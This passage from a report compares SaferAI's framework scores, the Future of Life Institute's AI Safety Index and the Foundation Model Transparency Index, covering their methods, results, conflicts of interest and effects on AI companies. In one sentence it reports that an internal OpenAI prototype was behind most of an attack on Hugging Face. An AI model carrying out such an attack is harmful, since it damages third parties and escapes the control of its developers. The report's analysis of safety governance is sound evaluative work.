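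Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24, ahead of Meta (21) and Google DeepMind (20). Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18, xAI and NVIDIA each scored 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8.

These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. In governance it would score 75 percent, against a median of 20. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which AI companies could copy. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is harder, and even the best provisions combined would score only 39 percent on it.

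SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, and the December scores are now out of date for several companies. Anthropic's score of 34 percent, for example, includes some credit for the promise to pause that the company dropped in February.

### How an omission becomes a zero

The governance part has six sections. Audit is worth 20 percent of it, split equally between internal and external audit. Oversight is worth another 20 percent, split equally between a board risk committee and bodies outside the board.

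A framework that mentions none of these four things scores zero for both audit and oversight, because both halves of each score are zero. Even if the rest of its governance is perfect, it can get at most 60 percent for governance. Since governance is a quarter of the total, the four omissions lower its overall score by 10 points out of 100.

This happened to NVIDIA, which got zero on all four. OpenAI's framework describes some outside checks and a board committee that can reverse management's decisions.

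| Governance section | Weight | NVIDIA's score | Points | OpenAI's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 44% | 10.9 | 28% | 6.9 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 35% | 7.0 | 48% | 9.7 |
| Audit | 20% | 0% | 0 | 25% | 5.0 |
| Oversight | 20% | 0% | 0 | 45% | 9.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 37% | 3.7 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Transparency | 5% | 37% | 1.8 | 53% | 2.7 |
| Governance total | 100% | | 23 | | 35 |

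OpenAI leads entirely because of its scores for audit and oversight. It scored 90 percent for its Safety and Security Committee and zero for other overseeing bodies, which gives it 45 percent for oversight. It scored 50 percent for external audit and zero for internal audit, a function Schuett wants every frontier developer to have.

As a listed American company, NVIDIA must have a board audit committee, but its safety framework earned no credit for one, so its zeros do not show that it lacks auditing. Similarly, if Google DeepMind's framework had described a board committee as fully as OpenAI's, its governance score would have risen from 12 to about 21 percent, and its overall score by about two points, enough to overtake Meta. Google would need such a committee to describe it honestly, but the score would not depend on whether the committee ever used its power.

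### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June, including model cards, benchmark results and news reports. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey, with some questions about their financial ties to the outsiders who test their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied.

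Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get the overall grade.

Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

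The grades for "governance and accountability" are less useful for judging safety bodies than the name suggests. Three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's legal structure and mandate. Anthropic's B in this domain is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone there can stop a release. Decision-making and oversight come up mainly in the safety frameworks domain.

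The written recommendations are more informative than the grades. The institute wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also tells OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company. OpenAI later disclosed that an internal prototype was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, which made that advice look prescient. But the same edition had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence from before the breach.

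The reviewers also looked at military use, a new indicator this year. They criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Anthropic had lost its Pentagon contracts for defending two limits, so it would probably have scored better on a rating based only on written policies. When reporters asked Dario Amodei about the company's possible role in one such strike, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He said the use did not violate Anthropic's limits because a person had made the final decision.

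### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. Of its 100 indicators, each worth one point, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

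According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. They used AI agents to help find information but checked every item themselves. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the results partly reflect how much effort a company put into the exercise.

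The average score was about 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and three others formed a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that the biggest developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

Only three of the index's indicators deal with accountability. One is whether an internal or external body reviews the main issues with a model before deployment, but its definition doesn't cover whether that body can stop the release. Outside those three, the index covers disclosure of the five largest government contracts for the model, which would help outsiders follow military use. The index scored Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which the companies have since replaced with newer models.

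| Company | Framework study, overall | Framework study, governance | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, governance | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C- | Middle group (as Google) |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ | Middle group |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
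| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F | 14 out of 100 |

### Documents and conduct

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their framework study measures only documents. A company would score badly if its framework were thin, even with good private procedures, and would score well with a detailed framework that it ignored. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that companies ought to publish the practices the study covers.

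xAI shows how misleading the result can be. It got 58 percent for risk culture, second only to Anthropic, partly because its framework states that xAI "seriously considers safety and security" and promises to protect whistleblowers. Half a year later, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, lost marks for advice and challenge when its framework stopped naming the councils that could approve a response to a dangerous model. The councils may have kept working as before, but outsiders could no longer use the framework to find out who was responsible, so the lower score was fair as a judgement of the framework.

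When SaferAI and the institute published earlier ratings in July 2025, Google DeepMind told TIME that the ratings did not "take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts" or all industry benchmarks. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, accepted that Google did some good safety research but said it made few solid commitments. Both can be right, because a company can employ capable safety researchers without making commitments that outsiders can check when a launch is urgent.

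The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring conduct because it includes benchmark results, incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. But the institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The index also leaves out topics on which companies publish too little, such as their spending on protecting model weights. The transparency index avoids some of this difficulty because it measures disclosure itself, but a company can disclose a great deal about a poor safety process.

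The three ratings are better than an inside investigation for comparing many companies and showing which promises are missing. They can't replace the kind of access METR had when it examined internal evidence at Anthropic, because an investigator inside a company can find out whether it keeps the promises it has made.

### How far graders agree

The institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that all the reviewers gave middling grades or that some gave high grades and others failing ones. Some reviewers didn't grade every domain, and each could weight the indicators differently.

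Stelling and colleagues discussed their scores until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but it does not show how often two people scoring separately would have agreed. They admit that the line between 25 and 50 percent is not always sharp. Moving a single audit criterion from 25 to 50 percent changes a company's total by about 0.6 points, and Anthropic leads OpenAI by only about one point. Two such judgements could therefore swap first and second place, but they could not close the much larger gap between either company and xAI.

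The ratings place Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of xAI but differ on whether Google DeepMind or Meta ranks higher. The framework study rated Meta slightly higher because its framework described threats in more detail and contained firmer commitments to monitor models after release. The institute rated Google DeepMind much higher after also considering its research and other safety work.

Even the agreement between the two ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, though the institute's own reviewers gave the grades. If SaferAI overlooked something important in a framework, it might be missing from both ratings.

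Work of the same quality can also score very differently on the two scales. The institute gave Anthropic's framework a B-, while the framework study gave an earlier version 34 percent. Changes to the framework may explain some of the difference, but the study also compares companies with an ideal that none of them is close to meeting. Each rating is more useful for comparing companies with one another than for measuring how safe a company is.

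### Who funds the raters

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for safer use of technology. An "unconditional" donation from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin allows it to operate independently, according to *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns*. This protects it from pressure by the companies it grades, but its grades can still reflect its own views. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company could oppose that policy and still test its models carefully. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey.

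SaferAI has a closer tie to G42, one of the companies it rated, because it helped write G42's framework. G42 then came third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues disclosed the connection, and readers can check the reasons for each score. But a framework written with SaferAI's help was likely to suit SaferAI's criteria, even if the graders were fair.

Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the transparency index, joined Google in October 2025. His colleagues had finalised the scores by then, and one of them independently reviewed his contributions. Google finished in the middle group with a lower score than the year before, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

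### Promises compared with actions

The framework study also found that six companies, including Mistral, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Inflection AI, had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published the frameworks they promised.

Stelling and colleagues also found that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had hacking abilities that exceeded the thresholds in the company's draft framework. In August, xAI published the final version without those thresholds. The draft was not binding, but a threshold is of little use if a company can remove it after a model crosses it.

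xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened parts of their frameworks without clearly explaining why. Anthropic, by contrast, published its reasons for dropping its promise to pause.

The Future of Life Institute counts OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that have weakened or abandoned promises to pause. OpenAI's case is less clear than Anthropic's because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still requires a halt in some circumstances. Axios concluded in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments built a lasting replacement.

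These comparisons cover promises that outsiders can check, for example by seeing whether a company published a document or dropped a threshold. Outsiders cannot check in the same way whether a company ran a dangerous-capability test properly or whether a safety team's objection reached the board.

### Changes in the scores

The AI Safety Index has had four editions. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum, gives the results of the first.

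| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | D | F |

Most of the improvement came early, and no company has scored above a C+. The institute has kept its indicators fairly stable, but it added two in 2026 and changed some reviewers, so a small change in a company's score between editions may not reflect a change at the company.

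SaferAI's scores changed most between October 2024 and July 2025. TIME reported that xAI rose from 0 to 18 percent and Meta from 14 to 22, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind fell. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) noted that Google DeepMind had previously scored twice as high as Meta. But SaferAI had also changed its method, from giving credit for research papers and system cards in 2024 to counting only the frameworks, with more detailed criteria. Anthropic's score also fell because the company had removed commitments to guard against insider threats days before releasing its Claude 4 models.

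The average score in the transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The third edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), uses stricter versions of several indicators, which explains part of the fall. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, they fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025.

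### Whether ratings change what companies do

The clearest effect came from the transparency index's second edition. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and discussed the details with them for several months. Wan and colleagues found that companies published new information on an average of nearly 17 indicators. Some revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training, and some set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. These changes concerned disclosure, not who could stop a launch, and the next edition suggests that some of them did not last.

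The Future of Life Institute has also persuaded companies to tell it more. Five leading companies answered its survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). But participation remains voluntary, and xAI did not answer in 2026.

The new safety frameworks are harder to attribute to ratings. Meta's and xAI's scores rose after they published theirs, but both companies had already promised at Seoul to publish them. New laws have since given companies another reason to publish. No company is known to have created a board committee, hired an internal auditor or delayed a model because of a poor rating.

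Ratings may influence companies more through legislation than through embarrassment, because a company can ignore a low score more easily than a legal requirement. According to Wan and colleagues, the first transparency index informed the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models.
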